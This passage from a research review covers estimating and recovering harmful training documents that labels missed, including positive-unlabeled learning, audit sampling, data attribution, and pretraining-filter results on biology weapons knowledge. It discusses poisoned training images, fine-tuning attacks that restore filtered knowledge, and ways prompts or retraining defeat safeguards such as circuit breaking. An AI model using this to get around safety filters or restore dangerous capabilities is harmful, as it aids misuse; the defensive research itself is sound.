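These results say little about rare harmful documents. Three of the four datasets were digits, photographs and newsgroup posts, and positives made up 40% to 50% of each. When positives are rare, the method depends heavily on an accurate class prior. du Plessis and colleagues worked out what happens when the developer uses an estimate π̂ in place of the true π. With their type of loss, a missed positive should carry a weight of π in training, and it actually carries

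2π̂ − π

Suppose that 1% of the corpus is harmful. An estimate of 0.7% gives missed harmful documents a weight of 0.4%, less than half of what it should be. At 0.5% the weight is zero, and a classifier that flags nothing has the lowest risk. An estimate of 2% gives three times the proper weight and presumably many false alarms. Kiryo and colleagues tried priors up to 20% too low or too high and found that low ones hurt performance more. On some datasets, a slightly high prior gave the best results, perhaps because it counteracted overfitting.

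### Two kinds of unlabeled pool

The derivation assumed that the pool is a random sample of the whole corpus. More often, developers have a pool of the documents left after removing the labeled ones. The class prior in this pool is lower. It is the original density multiplied by the residual share, or about 0.4% in the example with 60% recall.

A developer who applies the standard formula to the leftover pool refunds the loss of 1% of the documents when only 0.4% are harmful. The refund is too large, and the estimated loss on harmless documents comes out too low. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the correct risk for a leftover pool as

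R = π · E_P[ℓ(g, +)] − (1 − c)π · E_P[ℓ(g, −)] + (1 − cπ) · E_U[ℓ(g, −)]

where E_U now averages over the leftover documents only. By the same algebra, the developer can also put the labeled documents back into the pool without their labels and use the original formula. Wang and colleagues found that algorithms designed for the first kind of pool do significantly worse on the second unless someone makes this adjustment, and that many published comparisons ignored the difference. With the adjustment made, no single algorithm won on every dataset, and some early, simple ones did very well.

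If a developer collects harmful papers from a journal archive instead of the training corpus, those papers aren't a fraction of the corpus's harmful documents, so there is no label recall to estimate. The share of harmful documents in the pool is still meaningful, provided the papers are representative of the harmful documents there.

### Why the class prior is not in the data

Both approaches need c or π, and under SCAR either can be calculated from the other. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains why the data alone cannot determine them. An unlabeled document may be harmless, or it may be harmful and the labelers missed it. The same data can therefore result from few harmful documents and high labeling recall, or from many harmful documents and low recall.

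For example, suppose the classifier can't distinguish between 10,000 documents about culturing bacteria, and 3,000 of them are the only labeled documents in the corpus. If all 10,000 are harmful, recall is 30%. But the other 7,000 could be harmless papers on the same subject, in which case recall is 100%. Any number of harmful documents between 3,000 and 10,000 fits the data equally well. More documents of the same kind would not help, because the classifier's score would be 0.3 in every case.

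Choosing between these possibilities requires an extra assumption. The weakest of the usual ones is *irreducibility*, which means that the harmless documents contain no hidden subset distributed exactly like the harmful ones. This rules out the second possibility above, in which 7,000 harmless papers are indistinguishable from the harmful ones. If irreducibility holds, the true class prior is the largest value that fits the data, and c is the smallest, so recall in the example must be 30%.

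A stronger assumption, but one that is easier to use, is that every document in some known group is harmful, such as those that contain one particular protocol. If 300 of 500 such documents have labels, recall is 60%, whatever the rest of the corpus looks like. Assuming that the classes are separable is stronger still. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) and other papers present methods that estimate the prior from labeled positives and an unlabeled pool, but all of these methods need some assumption of this kind.

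*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that these assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to low recall. If SCAR holds but irreducibility fails, the method overestimates the number of missed documents, which is the safer mistake for a developer removing dangerous knowledge. Irreducibility may well fail for a classifier that uses only the technical terms in a document, since a vaccine paper and a dangerous protocol could contain the same ones.

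### When labelers find the easy cases

This reassurance holds only under SCAR, an assumption that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes as seldom met in practice. Suppose again that a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 harmful ones. Half of these contain obvious keywords, and the labelers find 90% of them. The other half explain similar material in plain language, and the labelers find 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the classes are separable and that the classifier learns the labeling probabilities perfectly.

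| | Harmful | Labeled | Missed | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With keywords | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Without keywords | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | |

True recall is 50%. Elkan and Noto's estimate is the average score of held-out labeled documents, nine tenths of which contain keywords:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The developer concludes that recall is 82% and that there are 5,000 / 0.82, or about 6,100, harmful documents. This implies that about 1,100 are missing, but the real number missing is 5,000. Using the highest score instead makes the estimate worse, with recall at 90% and about 560 documents missing.

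The error arises because documents that are easy to label have high scores and are also overrepresented among the labeled documents used to compute the average. With separable classes and a perfect classifier, the estimate equals c + v/c, where v is the variance of the labeling probability among harmful documents. Here that is 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. Uneven labeling makes v positive, so the estimate always overstates recall.

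The classifier also fails to find most of the missed documents. Dividing its scores by 0.82 gives about 1.10 for harmful documents with keywords and 0.12 for those without. With a cut-off of 0.5, it finds the 500 missed documents that contain keywords and none of the other 4,500. Recall rises from 50% to only 55%, but the developer believes it is now 90%. Testing the classifier on held-out labeled documents doesn't reveal the problem, because it does find 90% of those.

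A "probability" of 1.10 is a warning sign, since under SCAR no score should exceed c. But ordinary classifier errors can also push scores above the estimate of c, and a developer might round the resulting probabilities down to 1.

The risk formulas have the same weakness. The estimate of 6,100 harmful documents implies a class prior of 0.61%. The formula of du Plessis and colleagues would then give missed harmful documents only about a fifth of their proper weight, even without any error in the term it subtracts to correct for positives in the unlabeled pool. Xu, Li and colleagues encountered an error in that term in *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019), when they let a network pick likely positives from the pool and added them to the labeled set. The network picked obvious ones, which made the subtracted term too large and the estimated risk far too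 low. They therefore used the new positives only in the first term of the formula. A developer who adds a classifier's discoveries to the labeled harmful set would be wise to do the same.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a statistical test for SCAR. The test first estimates which documents are positive by taking all the labeled ones and adding the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the group's share of all documents matches the class prior. It then repeatedly assigns artificial labels at random within this group and checks whether the real labeled documents differ from the group more than the artificially labeled ones do. In the paper's experiments, the test detected various kinds of uneven labeling.

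The test takes the class prior as given, so a wrong prior can hide bias in the labels. In the keyword example, 90% of the labeled documents are keyword documents. With the true prior, keyword documents would make up 50% of the presumed harmful documents, so the test would easily detect the bias. With the estimate of 6,100, they would make up 82%, and the test should still detect it. But with the estimate based on the highest score, about 5,560, they would make up 90%, and the labels would look random. Passing the test therefore shows only that the labels are consistent with SCAR and that prior together. A random audit of the unlabeled documents would expose the underestimate, because it doesn't depend on how the labels arose.

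### Modeling how labelers choose

Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption than SCAR, called *selected at random* (SAR), under which the chance that a harmful document is labeled may depend on its observable features. For a harmful document with features x, this chance is called the *propensity score*, e(x). A developer who knows the propensity scores can correct for the missing labels by counting each labeled document as 1/e(x) harmful ones. In the keyword example, the 4,500 labeled documents with keywords count as 4,500/0.9 = 5,000, and the 500 without count as 500/0.1 = 5,000, which gives the correct total of 10,000.

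Bekker and colleagues turned this into a training loss. Each labeled document counts as a positive example with weight 1/e(x) and also as a negative example with weight 1 − 1/e(x), which is below zero. This second term cancels the loss from similar harmful documents that remain unlabeled. The loss is unbiased if the propensity scores e(x) are correct.

Weighting works less well when the scores are wrong. If the developer thinks that labelers catch 20% of the plain-language documents when they really catch 10%, the 500 labeled ones count as 2,500 instead of 5,000, and the estimate misses half of that group. If the labelers caught none, weighting can't help, because that group has no labeled documents to weight. A developer who has labeled scientific papers but no lecture transcripts would have this problem.

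Usually the developer has to estimate the propensity scores from the same incomplete labels. This brings back the identifiability problem in a worse form, because any unlabeled document could be harmless or harmful with a low propensity. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that labeling depends on fewer features than harmfulness does. If it depends only on whether a document contains keywords, the developer can split the corpus into documents with and without them. SCAR then holds within each part, and Elkan and Noto's method estimates a propensity of 0.9 for harmful documents with keywords and 0.1 for those without. The method still requires separable classes, irreducibility or a similar assumption within each part. That assumption may be hardest to defend for the plain-language documents, where a few thousand harmful ones are scattered among perhaps hundreds of thousands of harmless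 ones.

Splitting becomes impractical when many features affect labeling, so Bekker and colleagues also developed a method that alternates between estimating which documents are positive and estimating the propensity scores. They tested it on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts and medical records, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. It clearly outperformed two methods that assume SCAR. Treating every unlabeled example as negative also sometimes beat the SCAR methods, because those methods flagged roughly the right number of examples but the wrong ones. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers generated the labels themselves and gave the method the list of features that affected them.

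Without that kind of help, the method can fail. According to *PUe* (2026), it can assign propensities close to 1 to labeled examples and close to 0 to unlabeled ones. Each labeled document then represents only itself, so no harmful documents appear to be unlabeled. Modeling the labelers can also reduce accuracy when it isn't needed. On a set of photographs where SCAR held, Teisseyre and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for one SAR method and 81% for a SCAR method.

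Other researchers make different assumptions about how examples get labeled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) assumes that the chance of a label changes more smoothly from one example to the next than the chance of being positive does. Bekker and Davis also discuss the assumption that labelers are more likely to miss a positive example the more it resembles a negative one. This sounds plausible for harmful text, and it keeps the ranking of documents intact, but it isn't enough on its own to determine how many harmful documents the labelers missed. All of these approaches fail if labeling depended on something that the data don't record, such as which websites the reviewers visited.

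### Labels that represent only part of the problem

Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the labeled positives to be completely unlike the positives the developer wants to find. Their method requires two unlabeled pools, the second of which is the target. The labeled positives must be representative of the positives in the first pool, and the negatives must follow the same distribution in both. The developer must also know the class prior (the share of positives) in each pool, although Hammoudeh and Lowd offer a way to estimate it for the second.

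One of their methods starts by training a classifier on the first pool with ordinary PU learning. The classifier weights each document in that pool by its probability of being harmless, so the weighted pool can substitute for a labeled harmless set. A second classifier then learns from the weighted pool and the target pool to detect whatever the target pool contains beyond harmless text. It needs no examples of the new kind of harmful document.

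The method is best suited to cases where only the harmful material changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of spammers, who keep changing their messages to get past filters while legitimate email changes slowly. A developer with good labels for last year's web pages might use the method on this year's. It is much less suitable for going from scientific papers to forum posts, because harmless forum posts look very different from harmless papers and the second classifier could mistake them for harmful documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions if both the harmful and the harmless documents can differ without limit between the two pools.

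## How can developers estimate and find what their labels missed?

Developers can estimate how much harmful data their labels missed by auditing a random sample of the training data. Unlike positive-unlabeled learning, this works even when the labeled documents are unrepresentative, but it finds few harmful documents when they are rare. To find more, developers can search for training data that resembles the known examples or has a similar effect on the model.

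### Auditing the unlabeled pool

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must find every relevant document in a collection of millions. They use the term *elusion* for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how some review teams estimated elusion from a random sample.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged documents works well if the missed documents aren't too rare. In the earlier example, 4,000 harmful documents remained among 992,500 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 40 of them. Allowing for chance, the developer could estimate that the filter missed roughly 2,700 to 5,200 documents, and that label recall was between 54% and 69%.

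Suppose instead that the pool contains 100 million documents, the developer has labeled 20,000 harmful ones, and reviewers find nothing harmful in 10,000 random documents from the pool. If a share p of the pool is harmful, the probability that n random documents are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that the audit can't rule out at 95% confidence is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

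For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Here p could be as high as 0.03%, so up to about 30,000 harmful documents may remain. In that case the developer would have labeled only 20,000 of 50,000 harmful documents, so the audit guarantees only 40% recall. The table shows what other sample sizes would guarantee.

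| Random documents read, none harmful | Harmful documents that may remain | Guaranteed recall | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 125,000 | 14% | 40 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 40% | 167 hours |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 1,000 hours |
| 135,000 | 2,200 | 90% | 2,250 hours |

The result in the last row is hard to achieve because a single harmful document in the sample weakens the guarantee. Even if true recall were 95%, a sample of 135,000 would contain no harmful documents only about a quarter of the time. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that a small sample with no relevant documents can give a misleading impression of perfect recall, and compares ways of calculating a range instead.

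The first row uses 2,399 because it became a popular sample size in legal review. It is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But 2% of 100 million is 2 million documents, a hundred times the size of the labeled set. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of using such margins to greatly overstate how precisely they can estimate recall. It also objects to vendors who test their software but not the keyword search that came before it. O'Brien and colleagues' test on web pages had a similar gap because it covered only pages that their keyword list had already flagged.

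Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harmful documents are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless document in 1,000 as harmful, they will wrongly mark about ten in a sample of 10,000. For a collection of 100 million documents, that would add about 100,000 to the estimate of missed harmful documents. A second reviewer can easily check the documents marked harmful, but it is much harder to find harmful documents that the first reviewer marked harmless.

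### Sampling by classifier score

Suppose that 10,000 harmful documents remain in the pool of 100 million, and that a classifier puts 9,000 of them among the million highest-scoring documents. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole pool would contain one harmful document on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. In *stratified sampling*, reviewers take separate samples from the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. If they read 5,000 documents from the top million, they should find about 45 harmful ones. They would then estimate that the top million contains about 9,000, give or take 2,600.

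If developers read another 5,000 documents from the remaining 99 million, they will very probably find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 59,400 harmful documents could still be there. That is twice the limit they would have got by drawing all 10,000 of the documents they read from this group. Stratified sampling therefore gives a precise total only if developers assume that few harmful documents have low scores. A classifier trained on scientific papers might give every harmful lecture transcript a low score, and the estimate would then look precise but be far too low.

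A developer who suspects that the labels missed harmful material in one kind of document can sample those documents separately. For example, if the pool contains a million lecture transcripts and a random sample of 5,000 includes no harmful ones, the developer can be about 95% confident that the pool contains at most 600 harmful transcripts. This doesn't help with gaps that nobody has thought of.

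### Comparing two filters

*Capture–recapture* estimation uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the simplest version to Petersen's 1896 estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and Lincoln's 1930 estimate of the number of waterfowl. Researchers have since used the method to estimate the number of faults in software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

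Suppose that one filter finds 6,000 harmful documents, another finds 5,000, and 4,000 are in both sets. The second filter found two thirds of the documents that the first one found. If it also finds two thirds of all harmful documents, its 5,000 finds imply a total of 7,500. In general, with n₁ and n₂ documents found and m in common,

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Together the two filters found 7,000 different documents, so about 500 should remain.

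This reasoning requires the filters to be independent, which they aren't if they tend to miss the same documents. In the earlier example, half of the 10,000 harmful documents contain obvious keywords. If each of two filters finds 90% of the documents with keywords and 10% of those without, each finds 5,000. The filters have 4,100 documents in common (4,050 with keywords and 50 without), so the formula gives a total of about 6,100. Since the filters together find 5,900, the developer concludes that about 200 documents have escaped both, when the real number is 4,100. Elkan and Noto's method gave the same total of 6,100 for these labeling rates, because both estimates rely mostly on documents that are easy to find.

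*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the method to a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search found 49 markets on the topic and a search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. With a small correction for sample size, the estimated total was 91 (95% interval 78 to 104). The paper treats this as a diagnostic rather than a count, because dependence between the searches makes the estimate too low. Developers can't measure this dependence from two searches alone, which yield only three counts: items found by the first search only, by the second only and by both. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies* (2021) points out that a model that allows for dependence has more than three unknowns.

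False positives instead inflate the estimate. If 500 of the second filter's 5,000 documents are harmless and the first filter didn't flag them, the estimate should be 6,750, not 7,500. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) found the same problem when counting references in code, and recommends reporting the search's precision along with the estimate. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible total is not evidence that either one is small.

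More searches allow more elaborate estimates. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses one to decide when reviewers have found enough relevant documents, with a cautious version that relies on the 95% confidence interval. But comparing searches cannot count documents that none of them could find. A random audit of the whole corpus is the safest second search because it is independent of the labels by design. If it finds 100 harmful documents and the developer had already labeled 60 of them, the labels' recall is about 60%. Finding 100 harmful documents this way again requires a lot of reading.

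### Tracing model behavior to training data

To find missed documents, developers can start from something harmful the model does and look for the training examples behind it. Researchers call this *data attribution*. An *influence function* estimates how the loss on a chosen output q would change if training had left out an example z, without retraining the model. Up to its sign, which depends on convention, the score is

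∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the output q and on the training example z. If they point in similar directions, training on z also made q more likely. The *Hessian*, H, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it, though some leave it out and compare only the gradients. The formula also assumes that training ran until the loss reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large models.

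In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to repair image classifiers. They manipulated between 125 and 500 of 50,000 training images so that the model misclassified certain test images. Their method starts from one misclassified test image and scores every training image by its influence on that prediction. It then gives the test image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and recalculates the scores. Across several such changes, the scores of manipulated training images drop almost every time, while those of clean images show no consistent pattern, so the method flags the images with these repeated drops.

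Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. Ordinary influence functions achieved this in three of them. However, only 2% to 37% of the flagged images had been manipulated. Deleting the clean ones did little damage to these classifiers, but if a developer wanted reviewers to confirm each find, at 2% precision they would have to read 50 documents for every harmful one.

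The method's recall ranged from 19% to 100%. At 19% recall, removing the images it found still stopped the attack, because only a few of the manipulated images had any effect. When Li and colleagues removed the other 81% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. The influence of harmful text may also vary from document to document. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful fine-tuning examples cause much more misbehavior than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. Documents that have little effect on one model may therefore have more effect on its successor.

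A developer with a labeled harmful set might prefer to start the search from a known training example instead of an output. For the same attack, this method found 84% of the manipulated images in one dataset but only 8% in the other, where it left the attack intact. Li and colleagues argue that the manipulated images are linked more strongly to the error they cause together than to each other.

### Finding unsafe examples in fine-tuning data

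In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. They then ranked the training examples by their similarity to harmful outputs, using the models' *activations* (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) and the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The 250 highest-ranked examples included 97% to 99% of the harmful ones, compared with 24% to 29% for the best earlier method.

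All 250 came from one collection, as did the harmful prompts used to find them. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) show how much such conditions can matter. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the data by *embedding similarity*, which compares a model's internal representations of two texts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the ranking scored 0.989 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. After they added dangerous questions with safe replies to the data, the score fell to 0.585. A ready-made safety classifier's score barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. The ranking had apparently relied mostly on similarity in topic and style. For dangerous biology, the equivalent of the safe replies would be harmless papers about the same organisms.

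Jiao and colleagues also used embedding similarity to find the training examples behind particular facts, after replacing names so that matching words would not reveal the right ones. The top 50 results included 63% of the relevant examples, the same as for gradient similarity, compared with 31% for a word-matching search.

The study closest to a developer's situation is *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, by Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025). They used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious examples from over 41,000, had people confirm which were unsafe, and then ranked the whole dataset by gradient similarity to the confirmed ones. In one test, with 97 unsafe examples from real user conversations, the top 100 included 53% of the unsafe examples. In another, with more explicit material, the top 100 included 86%. The best classifier found 47% in the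 first test and 89% in the second, so gradient ranking had no clear advantage in recall.

Removing those 100 examples and retraining had very different effects in the two tests. Where the 100 included 86% of the unsafe examples, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered fell from 50% to 5%, although the test had only 20 prompts. Where they included 53%, the share fell only from 93% to 87%. A model trained without any of the unsafe data would have answered 67%. Pan and colleagues also searched for 150 gender-biased examples among about 10,000 short biographies. The top 100 by embedding similarity included 33% of them, and the top 100 by gradient similarity included 41% to 45%. A set of 100 could include at most 67% of the 150.

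### Attribution at pretraining scale

Pretraining data is harder to search, because a model learns most things from many documents at once. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on harmless grammatical patterns and facts. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing each pattern or fact, to confirm what the models learned from those sentences. With the best method, 30% to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern, depending on the pattern, and at most 35% contained the fact. A simple word-matching search found one of the patterns perfectly.

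Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the target. For a fact about Paris and France, for example, they often mentioned only one of the two. A developer looking for harmful documents would count these as false positives, but they may still support the capability. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and found that removing the most influential sentences their filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Attribution can therefore find some related material of the kind that partly preserved a capability after perfect filtering in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments.

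Data attribution doesn't always find documents whose removal changes a model's behavior. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that a model had picked up in fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of documents that attribution ranked highest had no effect on this phrase, even though fewer than 0.2% of documents contained the relevant words. For most habits, no method did better than removing documents at random. By contrast, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a model's new tendency to answer certain harmful requests to particular training examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced it. Dangerous knowledge might be easier to trace than a conversational habit, since fewer documents teach it, but these experiments did not test that.

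Computing time is another obstacle. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 fine-tuning examples with influence functions, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. At that rate, scoring the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take about 15 years on the same hardware. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates a direction associated with the unwanted trait inside the model, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about nine months for the whole corpus. Developers could divide either job among many machines. But the faster method sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were unlike the behavior of interest, which is when developers would most need help finding them.

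Developers can reduce the work by scoring documents in groups or scoring only a sample. *TiKMiX* (2025) calculates influence for whole groups of documents, because scoring them one by one takes too much computation in large-scale pretraining. A developer could use group scores to decide which websites or document types to inspect. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the full corpus, but this approach can't find missed documents outside the sample.

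### When known examples do not determine the rest

Better search methods can't fully solve the problem of missing labels. Goel and colleagues explain that whether developers can find unknown bad examples from known ones depends on how many are known, how many dimensions the data have and how complicated the difference between good and bad examples is. Results from learning theory suggest that the task may be impossible when there are few known examples, many dimensions and a subtle difference.

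In one experiment, the developer knows 500 manipulated images, each described by 3,072 numbers. Even a linear classifier has a weight for each number, so many settings of the weights would fit all 500 examples and still disagree about which other images are bad. The unlabeled images don't show which settings are right, because nobody knows which of those images are harmless.

This is a worst-case result. When harmful examples share an obvious pattern, a few can be enough, as the near-perfect results on 250 examples from one collection show. But missed documents often lack that pattern, which may be why the filter missed them. A developer can find a first such document through a random audit, then use it to search for similar ones.

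## How well does data filtering work when the classifier misses harmful text?

Filtering has left models doing no better than guessing on some tests of the targeted subject, but in other cases it has made little visible difference. Much depends on how much relevant text the filter misses. Developers can make a filter catch more of this text, but it then discards more harmless text.

### Building a filter

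Developers first have to define the subject they want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They treated this kind of knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted documents containing it as harmful.

The next step is to label a sample of documents. Of the papers collected for WMDP-Bio, 24,453 scientific papers on the subject served as harmful examples and 66,360 papers on general biology served as harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten papers and web pages labeled by a language model, which gave them 198,184 documents for training a classifier.

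The filter has to process the whole corpus with little computation, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first was the keyword list described earlier. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of its terms, and the filter kept these without further checks. The rest went to ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained to score text for harmfulness. It scored long documents in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk scored high. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the final model.

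Using a classifier to recheck documents flagged by a keyword list saves harmless documents from removal, but it can't recover harmful ones that the list missed. If the list catches 98% of the harmful documents and the classifier confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 88%.

Developers have to replace the flagged documents they remove. For the last part of training, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. Then they trained the model from scratch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

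### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues built filters of several strengths. The table shows how much each filter removed from the last 50 billion tokens of training data, which contained more science than the rest.

| Filter | Documents removed |
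|---|---|
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Keyword list alone | 9.36% |

The two-stage filter uses a threshold of 0.0105. If its scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would suit a developer who thinks missing a harmful document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. Its measured precision of 44% is probably higher than its precision on web pages, because more than a third of the test documents were harmful and harmful documents are much rarer on the web. The language model that O'Brien and colleagues used to label flagged web pages marked only 11% of them as harmful. If those pages were typical, the list removed nearly eight harmless documents for every harmful one, and the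 harmful documents it removed made up about 1% of the corpus.

### What filtering did to a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two ways, because always choosing the longest answer to the original questions gave an accuracy of 46%. For the multiple-choice test, they removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. In the second test, the model didn't see the list of options, and its answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

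| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Without options | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the prompt omitted the answer options. When the prompt included them, the models still scored about ten points above chance, which could reflect some remaining knowledge, remaining clues in the wording of the options, or both. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

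The choice of filter made little difference to these scores, but all the filters in the table were strict. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but they left it out of this comparison. That model would be a better guide to what happens when a filter misses a substantial amount of harmful text.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the harmful papers, in about 10,000 steps. They withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change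 the filtered models' scores.

This attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good training data might stop one. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

Filtering did not protect against information supplied in the prompt. The researchers asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of harmful papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Someone who already has the right document, or a model with a search tool, could therefore get around even a filter with perfect recall. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defenses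 worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried filtering real information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, and compared six ways of classifying documents. They had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they asked Claude to write some. They used its answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones.

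The best classifier in this test was Claude, given written instructions on what to flag. Its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they ran the small model on it and tried adding Claude as a second step.

Adding the better classifier made the filter worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier test was not a reliable guide because the documents Claude wrote for it differ too much from real web documents. If Claude could only clear documents that the small model had flagged, it could only have lowered the filter's recall. That would explain a weaker filter, but not a score above the unfiltered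 model's.

The small classifier worked better alone. With a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. Guessing scores 25%, so this removed a third of the model's margin over chance. On the full WMDP-Bio question set, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%, which removed 46% of the margin. The two results are fairly close given how much the models and filters differed.

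Chen and colleagues also read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

### What developers say about their own filters

OpenAI reported a less encouraging result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data using classifiers for weapons-related content that it had developed for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

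To test whether the filtering had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. They first trained both models not to refuse dangerous questions. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Kyle O'Brien has written that this result is hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and Anthropic.

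The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the comparison mainly tested halving some of the biology data. Marosi and Antal's formula predicts that a residual share of 50% would lower a 95% chance of a right answer only to about 90%. The comparison provides little evidence about the weapons filter, which OpenAI may have applied to both models.

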